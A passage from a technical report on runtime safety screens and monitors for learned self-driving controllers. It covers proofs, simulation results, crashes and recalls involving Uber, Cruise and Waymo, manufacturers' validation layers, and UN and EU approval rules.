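| Five barrier functions that look one step ahead | 0.25–1.22 | all | – |
| Barrier function with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Accept the action or brake | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Barrier function that looks ahead to a standstill | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

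Every collision under a one-step screen followed a moment when no action met the screen's condition. The car approaching a lorry at 35 m/s with a 1.5-second rule has the same problem. One of the five screens used the exact shapes of the vehicles and road and still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, so more accurate geometry did not make up for looking only one step ahead.

A screen that switched to the fallback after every rejection was just as safe as the new screen, but it switched 20 times as often. With either screen, about 1.2 vehicles got through per second, compared with 0.87 without one, because fewer crashes meant that more vehicles reached their exits.

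Xu and colleagues then trained the controllers further with the screen in place. So that the controllers would also learn to avoid collisions by themselves, the researchers subtracted points whenever the screen changed an action, in proportion to the size of the change. After 100 rounds of training:

- The screen changed 6.1% of the controllers' actions, down from 13.7%.
- Fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 decisions.
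- With the screen switched off, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre.

No vehicle crashed during this training. Ordinary training without a screen caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre, and the resulting controllers still had 0.59 per kilometre. When driving without the screen, the controllers trained with it also got more vehicles to their exits than before, so the improvement didn't come from timid driving. However, the screen changed 6.1% of decisions, which at ten decisions a second is a correction about every 1.6 seconds for each vehicle.

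To compare the screened controller with people, the researchers took recordings of 1,264 human-driven cars and vans at the roundabout and replaced every driver with a screened controller. The vehicles drove 115 kilometres without a collision, and the median trip took 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers, but the ride was much rougher. Most of the time saved came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers usually gave way unless the next circulating vehicle was at least 3.9 seconds away, while the screened controllers tended to go first if it was more than 1.4 seconds away.

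This works because the other vehicle is also automated and will brake. The screen has no right-of-way rule, so some of these entries would probably violate Pek's legal standard.

No collisions occurred, but the proof already rules them out in this simulator, which moves the vehicles with the same equations that the screen uses for its predictions. The test shows that the software works and that traffic keeps flowing, but not whether real tyres, radios and drivers match the proof's assumptions.

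### A shared problem for a highway shield

In 2025, ABZ, a conference on formal methods for software, asked its participants to make a learned driving agent safe on a simulated highway. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes one solution, a shield for several agents trained by trial and error. Each agent ranks its possible actions, such as speeding up or changing lanes, from best to worst. The shield takes the positions and speeds from the simulator and checks the top action in a formal model of the traffic. If it finds that the action could break the safety rule before the next check, it checks the next action in the ranking, and so on until one passes.

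The rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 30-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives three seconds. In one-lane and three-lane tests, the shield effectively prevented collisions and only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled.

Ranking the actions keeps the car close to the agent's first choice, and checking only as far as the next decision keeps the search short. But the two-second rule is weak at high speed. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 35 m/s satisfies the rule until the gap is 70 metres, but needs about 122 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². The rule also allows a car to follow 5 metres behind another at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing. At 20 m/s, RSS would require a gap of about 40 metres with the values used earlier. The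 tests show that the rule was good enough for the simulated traffic, which may never have braked as hard as RSS assumes.

### Warnings from the network's own signals

Some researchers look for signs of trouble in the planner itself. Their monitors only raise an alarm, so another part of the car would have to respond.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor that calculates risk from the numbers a driving network computes before it outputs a trajectory. In the networks they chose, separate groups of these numbers represent other road users, the car's own plan and the map. The monitor multiplies the numbers by learned weights and combines the results into a single risk score. It has at most 2,300 parameters and adds less than 3% to the computing time.

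The researchers trained the monitor on simulated drives to predict a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route within the next two seconds. They set the threshold so that the monitor would raise an alarm at no more than 5% of the moments without an upcoming failure. On test routes, it gave advance warning of 50% of DriveTransformer's failures, 73% of UniAD's and 71% of VAD's.

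The monitor distinguished risky moments from safe ones better than three existing methods, but it didn't always catch more failures. For DriveTransformer, it caught 50% of failures, while a simple measure of how much the plan and the controls had recently changed caught 51%. The car's own plan was the monitor's most useful source of information, and without it the monitor caught only 31% of DriveTransformer's failures.

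Choosing the threshold on the test routes makes the monitor look slightly better than it is. When Liang and colleagues kept the threshold from earlier routes and tested on 220 new ones, the monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of safe moments and caught about 70% of each planner's failures.

A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic braking. If the monitor ran at each of the simulator's 20 updates per second, it would raise one false alarm per second on average, though they would probably come in clusters. The warnings that did come were also late, roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure. A car at 20 m/s that braked at 5 m/s² would lose about 8 m/s in that time, which would make a crash less severe but often wouldn't prevent it.

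### Comparing the path with the stated reason

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, test another kind of warning on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a short reason before it produces a trajectory. A mismatch between the two, such as a stated lane change followed by a trajectory that stays in its lane, indicates an error. Their monitor measures the trajectory relative to the lanes on a detailed map, then uses a language model to judge whether it matches the reason.

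The researchers collected 150 pairs of stated reasons and trajectories from simulated drives and judged 50 of the reasons unreliable. Most of these cited something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. They tested the monitor only on the other 100 pairs. People had labelled nine of those trajectories unsafe, and the table shows how many of the nine each monitor flagged.

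| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and path compared by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |
| Reason and path compared by Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 |
| Another road user within two seconds' travel | 4 | 33 |
| Unusual camera images | 3 | 16 |

The comparison by Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, but it flagged 20% of the safe trajectories. Jev 1.14, a model that picks an answer without writing any text, takes about a tenth of a second per trajectory and can nearly keep up with a planner that produces ten a second, but it flagged 42% of the safe trajectories. Another judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took nearly four seconds per trajectory.

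Requiring two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm would lead to fewer false alarms. In a test with a small language model, this raised the share of alarms that pointed to a real mismatch from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of real mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

The two unsafe trajectories that the comparison missed both matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect comparison would have missed them. People also discarded unreliable reasons before the test, and a car would have no one on board to do this. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in all 150 pairs came with unreliable reasons, so the test excluded nearly half of the unsafe trajectories.

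### The misses that collision counts hide

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Real vehicles appear mainly in small trials, such as Pek's track runs and the tests with model cars. The distances are also short. VAD drove about 17 kilometres with CLRE. Even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, the 115 kilometres at the roundabout would, by the rule of three, only rule out a collision rate above one every 38 kilometres. Benchmarks include many hazards per kilometre, so each kilometre provides more evidence, but they repeat a limited number of situations.

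Collision counts also don't show what the screen did. In each of the 97 collisions that remained with CLRE, the screen may have passed an unsafe path, the fallback may have failed, or another driver may have been at fault. Better predictions would help in the first case and a better fallback in the second, but Hu and colleagues don't separate these cases. The count omits any unsafe path that the screen passed but that didn't lead to a collision.

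Only Yu and colleagues had people label each trajectory and then counted the unsafe ones that the monitor missed. It missed two of nine (22%), but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

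## When does a screened car still do harm?

A car can still hurt someone when its screen works exactly as proved. The car's estimate of the road may be wrong, another driver may break an assumption in the proof, or the fallback may be dangerous. Engineers sometimes weaken a check because it makes the car brake too often. Some harmful actions also break none of the screen's rules.

### A true gap of 38 metres

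Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the RSS rule requires a gap of 40.4 metres between them. The true gap is 38 metres, but the rear car measures it as 42. When the network proposes to carry on, the screen compares 42 with 40.4 and allows it. The action is unsafe because the true gap is too short, even though the screen has no bug and the narrow claim remains true.

Suppose the lead car now brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the rule allows for, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². It needs 2.4 metres more than it has, so it hits the lead car at about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). If it holds its speed during that half second instead, it stops with 3 metres to spare. Most errors of this size therefore cause no crash, so engineers may not notice them for a long time.

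An error margin would have prevented this miss. With a margin of 5 metres, the screen would compare 37 metres with 40.4 and brake. The margin can also be designed to grow when a measurement is old or something blocks the view.

With the margin, the car must keep a longer measured gap of 45.4 metres. Allowing for an error of 1 m/s in the lead car's speed would add 2.4 metres. A margin on the distance to an object doesn't help if the car has lost track of the object. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes such a case. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. Waymo finished updating its software for such situations on 6 November 2026.

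A second sensor that works differently can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If the car brakes whenever either of them reports an obstacle, it misses only one in 100,000, provided the errors are independent. But it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If the camera system raises one every 1,000 miles and the radar one every 500, the car brakes needlessly about every 333 miles. Requiring both to agree would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the car would then miss about 1.1% of obstacles, more than with either sensor alone.

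### Certified control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* (2021) that giving the screen its own simple perception system can't solve this problem. They want a monitor that engineers can verify, that intervenes only when necessary, and that prevents crashes in a wide range of ordinary conditions. A simple monitor might brake when at least 10% of the points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, are close to the car. It could miss a motorcycle, which may cover less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for falling snow. A program that could tell snow from motorcycles would avoid both errors but would be complicated and hard to verify.

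The alternative requires the controller to supply evidence with each action it proposes. The controller can use any method to find the evidence, including an unverified neural network, and a small program then checks that evidence. The approach relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to present but can't forge any.

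For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a selection of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests three things:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set size.

If the evidence passes, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be closer than the stopping distance. The controller has to show that the space is empty, so a branch it overlooks leaves a gap in the evidence. An ordinary detector lists only the objects it has found, so nothing in the list shows that it missed a branch.

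The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code carries out the tests correctly. They also used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 points, that evidence passing the tests rules out such obstacles.

*Certified Control*, an earlier paper on the same project by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the trials. The researchers put a lidar on a one-tenth-scale car and dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the remaining points were dense enough for the checker to accept. They then altered the controller so that it also mistook plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, for snow. The controller left the cables out of its evidence, and the checker found the gap and blocked the action.

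The size of the permitted gap limits what the checker can detect. With one setting, the evidence ruled out objects at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance, the checker would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. The lidar also had only 16 rows of sensors, so a thin horizontal barrier, such as the arm at a car park entrance, could lie between two rows. The checker also could not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

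The team also built a checker for lane following. It receives a camera image and two curves that the controller takes to be the lane's edges. It tests whether the curves are parallel, whether they are the right distance apart (12 feet on an American freeway), and whether they match visible markings in the image. Chow and colleagues ran it on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and it caught several errors in lane detection. Openpilot corrected each error by itself within a few seconds.

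This checker had more trouble than the lidar one. It rejected correct lanes when queuing cars hid the lines or when a line had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a real car. It can also mistake a bright streak of sunlight along a concrete barrier for a lane line. To address this, the researchers added lidar points to the evidence to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with the model car, they raised one line of tape on a platform so that it still looked right to the camera, and the combined checker rejected it. But the program that locates the ground remained unverified, so an error in it could still lead the checker to accept a false line.

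Certified control is probably the best fix so far for a screen that shares the network's mistakes about stationary obstacles. The trials show that a small program can catch errors in a much larger one, but they don't measure how often it would miss an obstacle on a real road. The lidar evidence can also show only that the lane is empty now. A cyclist could ride into it a second later, so the screen would still need assumptions about how cyclists move. An end-to-end network such as Alpamayo would need an extra program to assemble the evidence.

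### Drivers who brake harder or cut in closer

RSS rules out accidents only if every road user meets its duties, as Jackson and colleagues note. Suppose the rear car now measures everything correctly and follows at exactly 40.4 metres, while both cars still travel at 20 m/s. The table shows what happens if the lead car brakes harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s² and the rear car again responds as weakly as the rule allows.

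| Lead car | Rear car hits it at |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | no collision |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| Hits something and stops instantly | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |

Another driver can also cut in too close. Suppose a car moves into the lane 15 metres ahead of the rear car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is now far too small, though the rear car has done nothing wrong. After its half-second response time, the rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.1 seconds before the gap is large enough for its lower speed. If the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² immediately after cutting in, the rear car hits the car in front while going about 11 m/s (41 km/h) faster.

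The rear car can avoid this crash if its brakes can also deliver 8 m/s². If it braked that hard after the half second, it would stop with about 5 metres to spare. The proof relies on the rule's 4 m/s² of braking, but the screen doesn't have to limit the car to that when someone else has already broken the rules. However, harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react.

Sometimes a hazard appears too late for a screen to prevent a collision. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two unscreened driving networks in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. One network, SimLingo, had the child in view for only 0.65 seconds before hitting the child at 35.9 km/h. If the car was travelling at that speed throughout, the child was about 6.5 metres away when first visible. A screen that took 0.2 seconds to respond and then braked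 at 8 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 19 km/h, but the car would still have hit the child. The other network, LEAD, had 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. A screen that kept braking would at least have stopped the car from speeding up again.

The best response is to notice a broken assumption early and stop relying on it, as the Munich screen does when it detects a road user breaking a rule. The car has to slow down before it reaches places where a person could appear without warning. Engineers can also count how often people exceed each assumed limit and adjust the limits or the driving to match. Some breaches will still happen too late for the car to respond, so a company has to estimate how often they cause harm and include that estimate in its safety case.

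### When the fallback does the damage

The proof by induction assumes that the fallback leads to a safe state. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless car did much of its harm after it had stopped. The main official records of the incident are the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending the operator, Cruise, and Cruise's recall report to NHTSA.

A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and came to a stop. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. The car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

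The first impact was an extreme case of a broken assumption, because ordinary limits on pedestrians' movements don't allow for another car throwing someone into the lane. The dragging was a separate failure, which happened because the software had misclassified the collision. Moving out of traffic after a minor side collision is sensible, since a stationary car in a live lane can cause a second crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car. The official records don't describe a separate screen that approved the manoeuvre. A screen that checked only for objects in the path ahead could have approved it, because the pedestrian was under the car.

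California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

Less dramatic fallbacks can also go wrong. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that a Waymo car pulled over in an area closed off by cones. Its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars could use at the time only with a human driver. Other vehicles, some driven by people, followed it into the closure. Six Waymo cars got stuck, and staff needed about half an hour to clear the lanes. Stopping outside the traffic lane may have been safe for the first car, but it misled the drivers behind.

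The number of cars that stop at once also matters. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but dozens that stop for the same reason could block an ambulance. A proof about one car's fallback doesn't cover this risk.

Engineers can reduce these risks by giving the car several fallbacks and checking that the chosen one suits the situation. After any contact with a person, or with something the car can't identify, the car should stay where it is until somebody has looked. This will sometimes leave it blocking a lane after hitting only a cone. That seems the better mistake on a city street, but on a fast road the stationary car could cause a worse crash, so the choice has to depend on the road.

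Risky fallbacks also weaken the case for certified control. The checker can reject a safe action because a bug kept the controller from assembling good evidence. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose code has failed, but they admit that such rejections are more of a problem when the intervention is risky.

### Uber's one-second delay

A check that often brakes needlessly is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for drivers behind, so engineers are under pressure to delay its response or make it less sensitive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found such a delay when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

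On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s), which left enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

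Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had added a feature Uber called "action suppression". It held back emergency braking for one second while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. By then, only 0.2 seconds remained. The software was designed to brake fully only if that would prevent the collision. Since it was now too late, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gradually, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

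By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have reached her at about 17 mph, and she would have had nearly half a second longer to get clear. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the benefit would have been smaller, but braking without delay could still have saved her life.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which is closer to a separate screen. Uber's system disabled it whenever the computer was driving, because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

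The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. So the delay was not the only cause of the crash, but it removed the car's last chance to reduce the harm. Uber was relying on the operator during that second, and she wasn't paying attention.

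False alarms are a real problem, and a company can't just tell its engineers to tolerate them. A better response is to brake gently while the software checks whether the hazard is real. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second takes 2 m/s off the car's speed, which passengers would barely mind if the alarm were false. Once the software confirms the hazard, the car can brake fully, even if it can no longer avoid the collision. After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and changed the software to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. Engineers should also treat any change that makes a check slower or less sensitive as a change to the screen, and should measure the screen's miss rate again before the car returns to the road.

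### Into a closed freeway lane

A screen applies only the rules it was given. Tsai and Hariri (2026) show this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, using a simple highway simulator. They corrupted the car's high-level commands so that it would skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or run out of its allowance for the trip. A Simplex screen checked for collisions and similar dangers. The rate of restricted-zone violations was 0.31 both with and without the screen, because entering an empty restricted zone doesn't bring the car close to a collision.

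Tsai and Hariri then tried a monitor that also predicted whether a command would break the rules of the trip. It raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%. But it cut the rate of violations by only about half, to 0.15, even though it had the right rules and the researchers had chosen the faults themselves.

Waymo's cars have had a similar problem on real freeways. The table lists the main events of 2026.

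| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software in its driverless cars |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
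| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. California's regulators called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo recalled the software in all 4,488 of its cars but had no final fix by the end of November.

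Waymo gives two possible causes in its filing for the earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. The incidents in October and November show that the update wasn't enough.

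The role of Waymo's screen is much less clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a separate layer in the car that verifies the trajectories its model produces, but the recall filing doesn't mention this layer, and the news reports don't explain what it did. The screen may have no rule about closed lanes, in which case it could have worked as designed. It may have such a rule but have failed to recognise the cones, as the planner did. Or it may have recognised the closure but ranked another danger higher. Each possibility would need a different repair, and an outsider can't tell which one occurred.

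The absence of collisions could mean that the screen was preventing crashes inside the closed lanes, but with so few incidents it could also be luck. The main danger in a closed lane is to workers, who don't expect traffic there and may step out from behind a vehicle.

Construction zones are hard for learned controllers. Sahu and colleagues ran their two networks, again without a screen, on 75 simulated routes through work zones. LEAD collided on 36% of the routes and SimLingo on 45%, though both score well on a standard benchmark in the same simulator. Cones and barrels change where the lanes are, so a screen that gets lane positions from a map or painted lines may check actions against a layout that no longer applies.

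Some of Waymo's other recalls also involve rules that a collision check would lack. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reports that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

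It is worth adding a rule after each incident, for example that the car must never cross a line of cones, and the rule may be easy to check. But such a rule needs exceptions. A worker may wave the car through the cones, or a car that has entered a closure by mistake may have to cross them to get out. Until the car can recognise these exceptions, a company can keep its cars away from the places where the rule matters, as Waymo has done by taking its driverless cars off freeways.

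### When the screen is a neural network

No simple formula describes closed lanes, floodwater or an officer's hand signals, so a screen that checks for them will almost certainly need a neural network. Engineers can't prove that a large network recognises every closed lane in its camera images, whether it drives the car or checks the driving, so such a screen has the same problem it was meant to avoid.

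Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor nobody can verify adds little more confidence than a second implementation would, and that people tend to overestimate even this benefit. Their argument is strongest when both networks learned from similar data, since neither may have seen an unusual closure. It seems too pessimistic where engineers can measure the benefit, because a learned check that stops half of a network's real errors is useful even though nobody can prove which errors it will stop.

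Engineers can keep the proof by letting the learned check add restrictions but never remove any. An action must pass both the simple verified rule and the neural network. If the network wrongly approves an action, the verified rule still applies, so the car is no worse off than without the network. If the network wrongly rejects one, the car uses a fallback that the verified rule has already checked. The proof covers the same cases as before, and the network may prevent harm in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

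This arrangement can still do harm through needless braking. It also rules out some tempting uses of a learned check, such as letting a network overrule the verified rule and keep the car moving when it identifies an object ahead as a paper bag. If engineers allowed this, the car could hit a rock that the network mistook for a bag, and the proof would no longer rule out that collision.

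## What do manufacturers build and regulators accept?

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe a separate component that checks the actions a learned controller proposes, but neither description includes a measurement of how often the component misses an unsafe action. Regulators don't ask for this measurement. The main rules on automated driving don't require a proof about the network or a check on its actions, although a manufacturer can offer both as evidence that its car is safe.

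### Waymo's validation layer

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, describes how the company checks its driving model's actions. A separate "AI-based" system in the car compares every trajectory the model proposes with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The system's techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

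At least part of the check therefore seems to be learned. Engineers can prove that a short hand-written check applies its rule correctly, but they have to measure how often a learned one is wrong. Thirumalai doesn't explain which of Waymo's limits are fixed code or whether a learned part can overrule them. If it can, engineers couldn't prove the narrow claim even for the physical limits.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. In its 2025 account of the system, Waymo describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The same model produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo trains the smaller networks in the car from this model and gives them a similar structure. If the validation layer relies on these networks' output, a cyclist they miss could be absent from both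 the plan and the check. Using three kinds of sensor makes it less likely that the cyclist will be missing from the raw data, but a single encoder combines the data from all three and could still miss her.

Waymo also has a learned Critic, which reviews drives on the road and in simulation and flags bad behaviour. It works after the drive, so it isn't a screen, but engineers could use it to look for unsafe trajectories that the screen passed. Thirumalai says that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Waymo builds the Critic from the same large model as the driving system, so some of that risk remains, and people would still have to label a sample of trajectories independently.

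Waymo's published crash rates are for the whole service, so they don't show what the layer contributes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduces twelve criteria that the company applies before a major software update, a move to a new area or a change of vehicle. The criteria are a sensible way to decide on a release, but outsiders can't learn from them how often the layer steps in, or how often it fails to when it should.

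Waymo has a commercial interest in this debate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the outcome could decide whether Waymo benefits from its long head start or newer rivals reach the road faster. In the article, Thirumalai warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that competitors rely too much on single end-to-end systems. His point about the networks is still a good one, since nobody can verify them.

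### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software contains two sets of driving programs, called stacks. One is safety-certified and handles perception and planning, and the other is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company's wider safety system, Halos, pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

The safety benefit depends on how the stacks work together. The certified stack could check each of Alpamayo's trajectories, as a screen does. It could take over in an emergency, like the simple controller in Simplex. Or it could propose its own trajectory and leave the choice to another program, which might still pick an unsafe one. NVIDIA's product description doesn't specify which stack has final control.

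Certification can show that engineers followed a careful process and that a computer fault is unlikely to disable the brakes, but it doesn't measure the share of Alpamayo's unsafe trajectories that the other stack would stop. Car makers use one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when a component malfunctions. They use another, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, which can be the case when a car fails to detect a pedestrian.

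DRIVE AV debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as what NVIDIA calls a "Level 2++" system. Level 2 on the industry's scale means driver assistance, so a person has to supervise the car and take over when necessary. A low crash rate for the CLA would therefore reflect the driver's alertness as well as the two software stacks, and it couldn't show how the software would perform without supervision.

NVIDIA has also built Halos SAFE, a framework for collecting safety evidence. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* reports the company's argument that road tests alone can't show that critical failures happen only once in tens of millions of hours. The rule of three supports this argument, since showing a rate below one in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a failure, or 100 cars driving day and night for 34 years.

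Halos SAFE combines road tests with simulated scenarios that engineers can repeat and score. According to Motor1, Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee of safety. Engineers could still use it to produce the missing figure by sending thousands of unsafe trajectories to the check and publishing the results. NVIDIA's inspection lab separately verifies that other companies have integrated Halos components properly.

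Unlike a learned check, Mobileye's RSS is a hand-written rule that anyone can read, so outsiders can recompute the minimum gap and find mistakes in the formula, as Koopman and colleagues did. But publishing the formula doesn't show how often a car misjudges the gap or how often the formula permits something dangerous, so RSS doesn't come with a miss rate either.

### What the UN rules ask for

The new UN rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the versions are identical but have different legal effects. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not allow this. Neither version covers driver assistance, so the rules don't apply to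 a Level 2 car like the CLA.

The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force, despite the June 2026 vote. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice gives member countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. Otherwise it takes effect in January 2027.

The draft rules that Sidley describes include a requirement close to the broad claim, that an automated driving system "shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer doesn't have to prove this, but it does have to submit a safety case, run a safety management system that auditors inspect, and monitor its cars after they go on sale. Tests on tracks, on public roads and in simulation provide evidence, and the authorities can ask for more. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology.

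A manufacturer can therefore include a screen in its safety case. It might prove that the screen applies its rule correctly, and measure the screen's miss rate and how often the fallback succeeds. The authority must then decide how much weight to give this evidence without a threshold to compare it with.

When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe, and this requirement bears directly on how a screen should behave. Uber's test car in Tempe held back full braking once it could no longer prevent the crash, which a manufacturer would find hard to defend under this rule.

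The overall benchmark is harder to apply. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as driving at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Crash statistics can't establish whether a car meets this benchmark, because there is no crash rate for careful drivers alone.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) collects reports of the UN meetings, in which Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves room for new technology, but authorities could reach different conclusions from similar evidence. The UN forum has been working on a guide to interpreting the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists the guide as a draft due for restructuring by September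 2026.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the manufacturer to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions. This comparison is easier to make from crash data than a comparison with careful drivers.

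The manufacturer also has to outline the software's architecture, explain how the car stays safe when something fails, and describe its fallback strategy. The fallback, which the regulation calls a "minimal risk manoeuvre", stops the vehicle in a safe condition. A screen on the controller's actions would fit into this description, but the list of documents doesn't mention one, and it doesn't require a proof about the network.

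The EU's approval scheme began with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. In March 2026, the European Commission decided that automated valet parking was ready for larger numbers and added requirements for it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). These requirements are much more specific than the UN rules. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path in the direction it is driving. At that speed, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 7 metres, so a rule this strict is realistic in a car park, though it wouldn't be on a motorway.

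The tests are specific too. In one, a tester places an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or near the bottom of a ramp, and the car must detect it and stop. The approval authority sets the pass mark. Eight tests can reveal an obvious fault, but even if they were random trials, passing all eight would only show that the failure rate is below about 31%.

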